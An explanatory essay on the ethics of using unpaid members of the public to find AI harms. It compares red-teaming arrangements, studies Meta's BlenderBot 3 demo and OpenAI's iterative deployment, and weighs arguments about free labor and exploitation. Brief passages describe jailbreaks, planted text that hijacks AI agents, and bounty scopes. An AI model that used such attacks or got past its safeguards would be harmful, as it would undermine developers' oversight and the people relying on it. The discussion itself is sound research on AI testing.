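# The ethics of asking unpaid members of the public to find the harms of AI systems

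## Ways of getting outsiders to test an AI system

A generative AI model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to what a person types, says or shows it. These models sometimes produce things their makers never wanted, such as slurs, false accusations against real people, help with crimes, or bad advice to someone in distress. Harm discovery means finding the harmful things a system produces or does, either by using it or by trying to provoke them.

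Developers test AI systems largely with their own staff, but they also rely on outsiders, from hired specialists to people who happen to be using the product. Many of these outsiders are not paid for what they find, and some see things they would rather not have seen. The ethical debate is about whether it is fair to share the work and the unpleasantness this way, and what developers owe the outsiders in return.

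### Why developers look outside

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the messages that users will see and can check them before release. A chatbot composes each answer afresh, using patterns learned from an enormous stock of examples and usually an element of chance, so the same question can get a harmless reply one day and an ugly one the next. Users can also ask about anything, in many languages, for as long as they like. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) says designers struggle to anticipate every consequence because of this mix of broad use and unpredictable behaviour. When Meta announced its chatbot *BlenderBot 3* (2022), it said researchers "can't possibly predict or simulate every conversational scenario" in research settings alone.

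Some failures are strange and hard to foresee. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that people testing the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o found it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Other failures are easy to foresee with the right experience, which the developer's staff may lack. The non-profit Partnership on AI (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that helps survivors of domestic violence find local services and keep a record of what happened to them. A survivor testing it might think first of a partner who goes through her phone, which a programmer checking whether the advice is correct may miss.

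Ahmad and colleagues say that independent testers also make the results easier to trust, because they reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest. Cost is another reason to use outsiders, since a standing in-house team is expensive and smaller companies may not be able to afford one.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, to bring out harmful behaviour. The US military coined the term for having some of its own forces play the enemy in war games, with red standing for the Soviet Union (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Computer security specialists then borrowed it for teams that break into their own organisation's systems before a criminal does.

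*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on what counts as red-teaming. Its working definition is structured testing that usually takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation. On that definition, someone at home who asks a chatbot for a joke and gets a racist one has done harm discovery but not red-teaming. The developer still gains something if it hears about the joke. Much of the argument about unpaid testing concerns people in this position, so the wider term, harm discovery, is safer.

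### Seven arrangements

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The inducements for human testers ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Developers and organisers combine these inducements with different rules about access, tasks and secrecy, and seven of the combinations are common enough to have names.

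In a public demo, developers release an unfinished system for free and collect what users find. Meta released BlenderBot 3 this way in August 2022. Users had to be over 18 and in the United States. They also had to accept that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke it into offensive ones. Within days Meta had 70,000 conversations. About a quarter of the participants gave feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. They flagged 0.11 percent as inappropriate, or roughly 290 messages if the percentage refers to that total. The promise was an odd condition because participants were, in effect, agreeing not to red-team. Meta wanted the failures that turn up in natural conversation.

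The feedback button in a live product works similarly but has no end date. ChatGPT has a thumbs-down icon with a short menu of complaints, such as "Not factually correct". Gillespie and colleagues remark that users cannot tell how, or whether, a complaint reaches the system's designers. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI may use feedback "without restriction or compensation", and its *Europe Terms of Use* also rule out payment. The main terms warn that output may be offensive and that users rely on it at their own risk. They allow users as young as 13, with a parent's permission if under 18, whereas Meta's demo required users to be adults.

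At a volunteer event, organisers gather unpaid people for a limited time to test one or more systems. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes the largest early example, which took place at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in August 2023. More than 2,200 people worked in 50-minute slots on 21 challenges that the organisers had set in advance.

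A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay whoever first reports a flaw that meets published rules. The practice comes from computer security. The rules can be strict, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives no reward for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays up to that amount for exceptional security findings. A flaw bounty extends the offer beyond security holes to harmful or biased behaviour.

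Bug bounties now cover more of the harms of AI systems, but not all of them. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, for example, pays for planted text that hijacks someone else's AI agent at least half the time. It does not pay for a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that only produces rude language. Google drew a similar line in its AI bounty of October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company considers a reward scheme the wrong format for content problems and asks people to report them through the feedback tools inside its products. People who report offensive output, the kind of failure an ordinary user is most likely to recognise, are therefore not paid.

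Some bounties are private. In OpenAI's bounty on biological risks, which the company expanded in July (OpenAI, 2026), testers apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and attempt a challenge that the company has defined.

In a prize contest, many people test for a limited time and only the best results earn money. The other testers go unpaid, as do bounty hunters who find nothing. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

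Under a paid contract, testers earn money for their time or expertise, regardless of what they find. OpenAI recruited on these terms in 2023 for its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts in fields from chemistry to child safety. OpenAI chose whom to call for each project and said that as little as five hours a year would be useful. Gillespie and colleagues also describe partnerships that reward experts with prestige, job prospects or free use of the model instead of a fee.

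Companies can also use crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms without being anyone's employees. Early in the development of its models, Anthropic asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", according to instructions quoted by Gillespie and colleagues. The same people then judged how harmful the answers were, so each of them was exposed to the material twice.

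### The older job

Social media companies faced a similar problem long before chatbots. They employ content moderators, who review posts, images or videos to decide whether they break a platform's rules. Researchers have studied exposure to offensive material best among these workers, although moderation is not a way of testing AI. Gillespie and colleagues compare the two kinds of work at length. Both involve much the same material, from graphic violence and hate speech to child abuse, and the platforms too began with their own engineers before outsourcing the work. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder or secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms that come from seeing or hearing about other people's suffering.

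There is less research on the psychological effects of red-teaming than on those of content moderation, so arguments about red-teamers often rely on evidence about moderators. The comparison is imperfect because red-teamers may have to invent cruel content and type it in, whereas moderators look at what strangers have posted. Zhang and colleagues note that such testers expose themselves to content they have helped create. Somebody chatting with a public demo probably sees far less disturbing content than either group.

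### The arrangements side by side

The table describes the examples above, and other programmes of the same kind may have different rules. It also shows which points each arrangement leaves its organisers to decide.

| Arrangement | Who earns money | Who chose the task | Who sees the worst content | What support exists | Who owns the findings | May testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
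| Public demo (BlenderBot 3) | Nobody | The user, within Meta's conditions | Whoever happens to draw it out | A warning and an age limit | Meta collects feedback; users choose whether to share their chats | Meta's announced conditions include no ban |
| Feedback button (ChatGPT) | Nobody | The user | Any user | A warning in the terms | The user owns the output; OpenAI may use the feedback freely | Yes, within OpenAI's publication policy |
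| Volunteer event (DEF CON 2023) | No payment for time | The organisers | Volunteers who take on the offensive challenges | Therapists on call | Organisers and developers settle it | Event rules decide |
| Bug bounty (OpenAI's safety bounties) | The first to report a qualifying flaw | OpenAI, by setting the scope | Specialists; offensive text alone earns nothing | The announcements offer none | OpenAI receives the reports | Testers in the private bounty sign a nondisclosure agreement |
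| Prize contest (Gray Swan) | The winners | The organiser | The entrants | The organiser decides | Contest rules decide | Contest rules decide |
| Paid contract (OpenAI's network) | Every tester on a project | OpenAI, with room for experts to widen it | The expert in that field | Varies; Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources | OpenAI, which has published many of them | Often not; members' separate research stays free |
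| Crowdwork (Anthropic's early exercise) | Every worker | Anthropic | The crowdworkers | Safety measures designed with specialist advice | The client, as a rule | The work contract decides |

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, from Meta's dialogue research platform ParlAI, describes an option for American adults using the demo to share their chats with identifying details removed. Gillespie and colleagues report that DEF CON had therapists available and that nobody used them. The organisers inferred from this that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues doubt that inference.

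Paid testers tend to be bound to secrecy. Contracted experts sign nondisclosure agreements, while unpaid ChatGPT users can post screenshots of what they find. Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since publishing a working jailbreak helps people with bad intentions. But nondisclosure agreements have also kept workers from talking about their own conditions, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, and testers who can't discuss their work can't easily complain about it.

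Unpaid testers also face restrictions. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and the company can close the account of anyone who does. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) argue that many independent researchers never report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. They want developers to adopt legal language protecting good-faith research. Such protection is usually called a safe harbor, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith.

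The column on who chose the task is important because whoever writes the instructions influences both the results and the testers' experience. Feffer and colleagues argue that this person limits what the testers can find. The same person also decides what the testers will have to look at. A demo user can change the subject, but a crowdworker who does so may lose the job.

### Three separate questions

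Asking outsiders to test an AI system raises questions about whether testers get a fair reward, whether exposure to offensive material falls fairly on different people, and whether the people at risk agreed to it. Writers on AI testing often answer these questions together. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, recommend mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent in a single sentence, as remedies for harm to testers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) likewise names poor pay and poor psychological support together as burdens on people who evaluate harmful content. Both lists are sensible, but their items concern different questions, and a developer can get one right while getting another badly wrong.

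Paying testers well does not ensure that the worst material is divided fairly among them. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, one interviewee described managers moving the testing of AI pornography from men to women until women did all of it, a division that higher pay would not have made fair.

A BlenderBot user was in nearly the opposite position. She earned nothing, but she was an adult, had read a warning, could close the window, and was unlikely to be offended by any given message. Any wrong in her situation is more likely to be that Meta got useful work from her for free than that it exposed her to harm.

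Consent raises harder problems. Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands the risks and can withdraw. A contracted expert can come near that standard, provided the developer explains what the work involves. It is much less clear that a fifteen-year-old who has clicked through ChatGPT's terms meets it, even with a parent's permission. Some of the people at risk are third parties, who neither use the system nor agreed to its release. If a chatbot falsely accuses a man of a crime, for example, payment or counselling for testers does not help him.

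There are four competing views on these questions. Defenders of open testing argue that it benefits everyone, since the public gets free access and safer systems while developers learn what no closed team would have found. Critics concerned with labour argue that testers should be paid, because a company that profits from their findings should share the gain, even with those who were happy to help for nothing. A third view, concerned with health, holds that whoever leads people into disturbing material owes them a duty of care, whether or not they are paid. The fourth and broadest view holds that public release is itself an experiment on people, and so needs the consent and outside oversight that such experiments need elsewhere.

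## The case for open, unpaid testing

Some developers defend the view that open testing benefits everyone. In the technical report on BlenderBot 3, Meta's researchers advocated public deployment as an alternative to paying crowdworkers for conversations. They argued that paid collection could not grow large enough and "may not reflect the interests of organic users", meaning people who talk to a chatbot because they want to.

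### Five arguments

The view draws on five arguments, and few people hold all of them. With the premises written out, they run as follows.

1. Coverage: People use a chatbot in more ways than any hired team can imagine or act out. A developer can fix only the failures it knows about. So it has to let real users in if it wants to make the system safe.
2. Gradual release: Some faults show up only in real use, however carefully a developer tests beforehand. A fault in a weak system does less damage than the same fault in a powerful one. So developers should release weaker systems early and apply the lessons to stronger ones.
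3. Motive: A company does not wrong people merely by leaving them unpaid for something they chose freely, understand and can stop at any time. Many testers take part on those terms, out of curiosity, for fun or from civic concern. So the company does not wrong them.
4. Publication: The public can judge a system only if outsiders can report its failures openly. Hired testers often sign nondisclosure agreements, and ordinary users don't. So the public needs testers whom the developer has not hired.
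5. A say in what counts as harm: People disagree about which answers are harmful. Those who will live with the answers have at least as good a claim to decide as the developer's employees. So testing should be open to them.

Only the argument from motive directly defends leaving testers unpaid. The others favour openness, and a developer could open a system to everybody and still pay for useful reports. On coverage, defenders can reply that payment changes behaviour, because hired testers talk about whatever their instructions suggest. Meta's report makes this point about crowdworkers, whose instructions typically determine what the data will contain. This is a decent reason not to pay people for chatting, but a much weaker reason not to pay someone afterwards for a report that turned out to matter.

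### BlenderBot 3 in public

BlenderBot 3 is a good historical test of these arguments because Meta published its reasons for the release, many of the conversations, and its own analysis of those conversations.

Meta opened the demo on August 5, 2022. Users had to meet the age limit, promise not to provoke the bot, and acknowledge that it was for "research and entertainment purposes only". In its announcement, Meta said it was collecting feedback because the bot was sometimes rude.

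Users of Meta's demo could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon on any message. A thumbs-down let them choose a reason, such as off-topic, nonsensical, rude or spam-like, and they could also type a comment. In return, the demo showed them which search results or stored memories had gone into a message, which Meta hoped would teach the public a little about how AI works. The company also expected sabotage. Its researchers cited the adversarial users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft quickly withdrew in 2016 after it produced Holocaust denial and misogyny. They developed training methods that gave less weight to suspicious feedback and used people's behaviour across conversations to work out whom to trust.

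On the Monday after the launch, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that Meta's chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about the 2020 US election. Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had posted screenshots in which it claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". It had also told people it was a Christian, and *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reported that it had claimed to be a plumber.

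Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the release the same day. She conceded that the responses were painful to see, but argued that public demos were important for building robust systems and closing the gap between a research model and a product. Meta added her statement to its launch post, along with the low share of messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

Meyer, a journalist writing from Berlin, thought the defence "actually fair enough", since hardly anyone would want a company to fully release a chatbot that produced dangerous trash. He objected instead that Meta had excluded everyone outside the United States. He could see why this was legally convenient, given how German courts treat Holocaust denial, but he thought American testers would produce a parochial product. His objection is awkward for the coverage argument, because Meta justified the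 demo by the variety of real users but opened it only to adults in one country, in one language.

### What the users gave Meta

Fuller results came in June 2023, when Meta's ParlAI published the conversations that users had agreed to share. The release contained over 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 items of feedback. The accompanying paper analysed the conversations from the first three and a half months, which Meta used to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

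The paper's results support the defenders' main point that the public's contributions were useful. Evaluators rated 94.4 percent of the new model's responses as good, against 85.3 percent for the old one, so the share of bad responses fell by more than half. The new model was also safer in challenging conversations, according to ParlAI. But the training also used ratings from paid crowdworkers, so the public does not deserve all the credit. These results don't show whether paid testers alone could have found the same faults.

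The analysis casts doubt on Pineau's reassuring figure. Users flagged about 0.1 percent of the bot's messages as inappropriate, but crowdworkers who rated a sample, with three people judging each message, found 1.1 percent inappropriate. At that rate, the 2.76 million bot messages in the analysis would include roughly 30,000 inappropriate ones. Only 31 percent of users ever gave feedback, so the low rate of complaints was a poor measure of how often the bot produced inappropriate messages. The flags were also noisy, since the crowdworkers judged nearly half of the 2,272 messages that users had marked inappropriate to be good.

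Some users also ignored the spirit of Meta's conditions. The ParlAI researchers classed about 30 percent of participants as holding adversarial conversations or sending toxic messages. They admitted that this classification was crude, because it depended on how often an automatic filter flagged messages. In those conversations the bot produced inappropriate messages 2.4 percent of the time, four times the rate in ordinary ones. The researchers welcomed both kinds of conversation because they wanted the model to behave well under provocation too, so Meta learned from behaviour that its own conditions discouraged.

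Open testing did not remove the need for paid workers, either. It gave them a different and perhaps nastier job, because the human messages in these conversations were much ruder than the machine's. Crowdworkers judged 10.3 percent of the human messages inappropriate, and 23 percent of those in the adversarial group. They had to read these messages to separate the useful feedback from the abuse. Most demo users probably saw very little offensive material, but a count of the people exposed to it should include the crowdworkers.

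### Learning while the stakes are low

Meta presented BlenderBot as research, while OpenAI has used the argument for gradual release, which it calls "iterative deployment", to justify putting products on the market. The idea is to release increasingly capable systems, see how people use and misuse them, and adjust both the safeguards and the next system.

OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its models in June 2020. In 2022, it said this had taught it things about misuse that it could not have learned without real-world deployment. In 2023, it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", a sentence it later repeated to a US government agency. It added that it could not predict all the ways people would benefit from its technology or abuse it.

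OpenAI published the most developed version of the argument in 2023, in its plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It observed that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without trying things out. If developers kept AI systems in the laboratory until they were very powerful, society might have only one chance to get the release right. A gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks, give governments time to regulate, and allow everyone to work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

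This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone enjoying the testing. Its claim is that early users gain from a slow introduction. But it does depend on the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment, which OpenAI wrote could shift at some point. The company said it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

By 2025 OpenAI was calling iterative deployment a principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted it with the handling of GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first held back for fear of malicious use. The document linked that caution to an older view of AI development. It instead described development as continuous, with developers learning from the current system how to make the next one safe.

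Critics have questioned whether lessons from one system carry over to the next. Trager, one of the outside experts quoted by Fortune (2025), said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. The case against treating release as an experiment starts with the fact that some of the people exposed will never have used the system.

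The stakes have also risen since 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it needed stronger safeguards. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

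Neither statement abandons gradual release, and a defender can say that stronger safeguards are the adjustment OpenAI promised. Still, the premise that the stakes are low now needs checking for each kind of harm. It remains plausible for a chatbot that tells tasteless jokes, where one user sees the failure, reports it and closes the window. The premise is hard to accept for a model that can break into well-protected computers, because the first person to discover what the safeguards miss may not want to report it.

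### Why people help for nothing

The argument from motive depends on facts about the testers, and the evidence is thin. In a Meta study, *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 Americans after they tried a research chatbot. Participants rated their willingness to contribute to AI research by giving feedback at 4 out of 5 on average. But each was paid $100 for a 90-minute session, and people in a company's study may tell the company what it would like to hear. One participant, who said "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," felt that evaluation could wait until afterwards.

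People's behavior in the demo is better evidence, because nobody was paying them. Nearly a third gave feedback at least once. Others were evidently there for amusement, and asked the bot for its opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meyer reported that it called him "a good businessman" or "too creepy and manipulative", depending on who asked. It would be strange to say that Meta owed these people wages, because they got what they came for and the company had told them that the demo was for research and entertainment.

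Another motive is civic concern, which seems more common among those who organise public testing. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes an industry safety specialist, whom it calls Emily, on why she helped to set up a public competition. She said that safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people". Someone who takes part for that reason, like a volunteer who counts birds for a conservation charity, wants the result more than a fee.

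These examples suggest that the argument from motive works well for people who know they are testing and would lose little by leaving, such as a visitor to the BlenderBot site or a volunteer at a weekend event. It barely applies to someone who presses thumbs-down in ChatGPT because it has just botched her job application. She came for help with the application, and the developer collects her complaint as a by-product. She may not mind, but she didn't press the button out of curiosity, fun or civic concern.

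### Freedom to publish

Horwitz's screenshots illustrate the publication argument. An outsider tried the bot, found something ugly and published it during the bot's first weekend or very soon after, and Meta's head of research had to respond in public. A contracted tester who found the same thing would probably have written a confidential report. Meta might have fixed the fault just as quickly, but readers could not have judged whether the company should have released the bot.

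Recent arrangements for expert testers are more open than a plain nondisclosure agreement, though they still have rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises. The protocols include set periods for publication and responsible disclosure. Good oversight needs both these organisations, which can study things no ordinary user could reach, and outsiders like Horwitz, who can publish at once.

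Testers are free to publish, however, because they haven't signed a secrecy agreement, not because they are unpaid. Horwitz was a journalist paid by his newspaper, and he could publish because he didn't work for Meta. A developer could pay testers and still let them publish, subject to a delay while it fixes anything dangerous. So this argument is an objection to the usual terms of paid testing, but it doesn't give developers a reason to avoid paying.

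### Who decides what counts as harm

Everyone would agree that some outputs are failures, such as a recipe that would poison the cook, but people dispute others. Singh and colleagues describe the dispute in February 2024 over Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers. The cause was a hidden correction meant to stop the model from, for example, drawing every chief executive as a white man. Some critics wanted AI images to avoid repeating historical bias, and others thought erasing it falsified history. More testing by Google's engineers could not have settled that disagreement, because it was about what the model ought to do.

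*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that in-house testing teams are too uniform and favour the developer's list of harms over the descriptions that users would give. The paper adds that most people who can run expert tests on a large scale work for AI laboratories, while the smaller companies that build products on the laboratories' models may simply trust that the models are safe. Public bodies have mostly stayed out of this testing.

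Their remedy is public red-teaming, in which a public body and a non-profit jointly organise tests of systems that developers submit. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit to which several of the authors belong, tried it three times in late 2024.

The first exercise took place online with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three everyday settings, trying to get harmful food advice out of a meal planner, false information out of a travel adviser and plot spoilers out of a film guide. The second was held at a security conference that October. The organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers and had them test office software from four developers. The third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.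 It produced data for new tests, which the Singapore government is developing further.

The Singapore exercise best illustrates what affected people can add. A team in California can translate its list of slurs into another language, but may not know which remarks about a region or a religion would hurt people who speak it. Kennedy and colleagues argue that drawing testers from a whole country or region grounds the results in local norms. They also think a public partner helps civil society keep its power over the agenda. The spoiler task shows that the organisers also choose what to look for, since few members of the public would have put spoilers near the top of a list of dangers.

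### Protected or used?

One objection is that the civic argument suits a public body or a charity much better than a company. Unpaid testing resembles jury service or a neighbourhood clean-up when a standards institute asks citizens to do it and uses the results for the public, but it looks more like free research when a company asks for it, keeps the findings and sells the improved product.

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Their study draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, including the one at DEF CON in 2023, which one of the two organisations behind the study helped to host. They conclude that public events teach people how AI systems fail, which has value whoever runs them. But participants can only evaluate systems that companies have already built, and have no direct influence on those still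 in development. This gives them less of a say than the civic argument promises. Singh and colleagues want organisers to be accountable for how they respond to what participants find, and to give participants something in return.

One reply from defenders is that a company can share the findings. Meta released the shared conversations to other researchers, and ParlAI described them as, to its knowledge, the first data of their kind open to the research community. Meta also published the smaller versions of the model and offered the largest to approved researchers. On this view, the demo's users contributed to a shared body of knowledge, even though a company hosted the demo. The company gained as well, but that does not cancel the public benefit. Behrooz and colleagues list showing off what a new model can do among the usual goals of such demos, and Meta hoped the work would eventually lead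 to products.

This reply is convincing for BlenderBot and for any developer that also publishes what its testers find, but not for a company that takes feedback under its terms of use and publishes nothing. A charity could also withhold its results, so the objection does not separate companies from charities as neatly as it first seems to. Whether outsiders can see and use the findings matters more than which kind of organization collected them.

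The other reply applies even to secretive companies. Suppose a volunteer reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, and the developer fixes it. Every later user is safer. If her aim was to protect them, she has succeeded, even if the developer also profits. In the same way, people who report a broken step at a railway station usually do so without considering whether the railway is privately owned.

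The comparison is fair as long as the railway mends the step. A volunteer can check whether a staircase has been repaired, but she often can't tell whether a developer has acted on her report. The second reply therefore depends on developers telling testers what they did with their findings. Even then, the reply shows only that her help did good. A company may still take unfair advantage of someone who was glad to help, and critics concerned with labour think that many companies do.

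## The case that testers are owed pay

In 2023, Louisa Bartolo and Dominique Carlon, who study media and communications, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued in Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws* that red-teaming should be both public and paid. OpenAI had recently invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, and the three academics supported paying the network's members but objected to the secrecy of their work. People who post a chatbot's blunders on Reddit or TikTok work in public without pay.

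Bartolo and colleagues call these posts free labor for the company behind the chatbot. The developer can block a shared prompt that gets past the safeguards, and can learn from a screenshot of a slur what it must fix before customers will believe the product is safe. In their view, social media companies set this pattern by releasing flawed products and leaving the public to deal with the problems.

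They see nothing wrong with unpaid work for Wikipedia, because it is a non-profit and its volunteers believe in its purpose. But they think a company that makes money from a potentially dangerous product should pay the people who make it safer. They also want bug bounties to cover every kind of harm, and developers to publish whatever red-teamers find after release. Because these costs could drive out start-ups, they suggest a tax on AI revenue, with higher rates for larger firms, to fund government-sponsored testing.

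This proposal combines two reasons for paying testers. The first is that money would attract more of them, with a wider range of backgrounds and languages. The second is that people who have done useful work deserve a reward, even if they would have done it anyway. Only the second reason applies to a developer that already has more free help than it can use.

The comparison with Wikipedia suggests that whether volunteers are owed pay depends on who profits, but it also seems to depend on what they do and on whose terms. Suppose a woman visits a privately owned nursing home every week to read to the residents. The owners gain a little from her visits, but few people would say they wrong her by not paying. If the manager put her on a rota to wash and feed the residents, many would change their minds, because the home would otherwise have to hire someone.

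### Free labor

The term "free labor" was well established by then. Terranova (2000), in *Free labor*, applied it to the unpaid work of internet users, which she described as voluntary and sometimes exploited. She called this work the most consistent trait of the internet economy. She built on the view of the Italian autonomists, a school of Marxists, that work had spread from the factory into the rest of society. On this view, people can create value for a company while they chat or build web pages, without thinking of it as work.

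A later edition of Terranova's *Free Labor* (2003) opens with volunteers at America Online (AOL), then a leading internet provider. In early 1999, seven of its roughly 15,000 volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. They had been glad to help until they began to see themselves as unpaid staff.

Terranova's account fits the ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-down over a botched job application. But if free labor is only sometimes exploited, calling her feedback free labor doesn't show that she was exploited. *From Terranova to Terra Firma*, a critique in the Economic and Labour Relations Review, questions the concept of "free" or "immaterial" labor and discusses a related claim by the theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri that labor now "functions outside measure". If that were true of testing, it would also be hard to say what anyone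 was owed, because a claim for pay needs some measure of hours or results.

### How a willing person can be exploited

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. The clearest cases involve force, fraud or harm, and a typical public demo involves none of these. Its users choose to take part and get some amusement or help from it. So if the developer exploits them, it must be through an exchange that benefits both sides.

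Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation, and Alan Wertheimer's 1996 book on exploitation is the standard treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) explains it with the example of a hiker lost in the desert. A passer-by offers her a bottle of water for $1,000, and she agrees. The water saves her life, so she is far better off than if he had walked past, though worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Most people still think he has taken unfair advantage of her.

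That leaves the problem of defining a fair deal. The hiker's case shows why it can't be an equal split of the gains. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9 percent of the gains, so a rule requiring an equal split would count her as the exploiter. Similarly, a chatbot user who gets excellent free help with a legal letter may gain much more than the developer does from her one complaint.

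Wertheimer proposed instead that the fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is under undue pressure or knows much more than the other. Bottled water would cost a dollar or two in such a market, so $1,000 is unfair. He cautioned that such a price "may or may not be a 'just price', all things considered".

Both of his conditions have attracted objections. People can fairly charge for some kinds of knowledge, as universities do through tuition. They can also fairly profit from some kinds of pressure, as a sandwich seller does when a customer has forgotten her lunch. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* summarises a broader complaint from Ruth Sample, who finds the test conservative because it looks only at the terms of one transaction and ignores how rich or poor the two sides are.

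### Five thousand testers

Suppose a developer opens a demo and 5,000 people test it for half an hour each. A hired tester would cost $25 an hour. Fifty of the visitors find a fault the developer did not know about.

The public has given 2,500 hours of testing, which would have cost the developer $62,500 at the hired rate. Each person's share of that saving is $12.50.

The developer probably wouldn't have bought all 2,500 hours of testing, so it probably saved less than $62,500 in wages. Hired testers can follow a plan and avoid repeating each other's work. If they found new faults twice as fast as the public, they would have needed only 1,250 hours to find 50 faults, and the developer would have saved $31,250. But if hired testers would never have found some of the faults, those faults could be worth far more to the developer than the wages it saved. The wage bill is therefore a convenient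 measure of the public's contribution, but it doesn't reliably show how much the developer gained.

Wertheimer's test gives different results for different people in this example. Plenty of people will chat with a new bot for nothing, and some would pay to try it, so a competitive market might well set the price of a casual half hour at zero. The hired tester's $25 pays for her to turn up when the developer needs her, follow instructions she may find dull or unpleasant, and write a report that an engineer can use.

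Few half-hour chats uncover a new fault. If hired testers found faults at the same rate as the public, the developer would have to pay for 50 hours of testing, or $1,250, to find each new one. Someone who found a fault and knew this might ask for a few hundred dollars, and the developer would have reason to agree. In practice, finders don't know what their reports are worth, and the developer may be the only lawful buyer. Wertheimer's hypothetical market removes both disadvantages. His test therefore supports some payment for a valuable finding much more strongly than it supports an hourly wage for every visitor.

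The few hundred dollars is a guess, because nobody can observe a hypothetical market. A developer could reply that the finder would have reported the problem for free. But her willingness to do that doesn't settle what would be fair, just as the hiker's willingness to pay $1,000 doesn't make that a fair price.

### Can an unpaid demo be worse than no demo?

Defenders of unpaid demos have a more ambitious reply, which would work even if the fair price were well above zero. Philosophers call it the nonworseness claim. It holds that if it is permissible not to deal with someone at all, then dealing with them cannot be morally worse, provided both sides agree, both gain and nobody else suffers.

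Applied to BlenderBot 3, the argument runs as follows.

1. Meta would have wronged nobody by keeping the bot in its laboratory.
2. The people who used the demo agreed to do so, and preferred using it without pay to not using it.
3. Meta gained too, and the demo harmed nobody else.
4. The nonworseness claim is true.
5. So offering the demo without pay was no worse than offering no demo.

Meta was surely free to keep BlenderBot in the laboratory, since nobody had a right to chat with it. A critic can sometimes accept the nonworseness claim and still condemn exploitation by deciding that doing nothing is worse than it seemed. For example, someone who sells overpriced generators after a hurricane may be no worse than someone who stays at home, and the critic may conclude that the person at home should have helped. That response isn't available here, because it would be odd to say that a company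 did wrong by keeping a rude chatbot to itself.

Critics can more easily challenge the assumption that the demo harms nobody else. Hired testers could lose work if volunteers can produce the same results. In the example, 2,500 unpaid hours might replace the work of a contractor who needed the money. The bot can also harm third parties, though paying its users would not prevent that.

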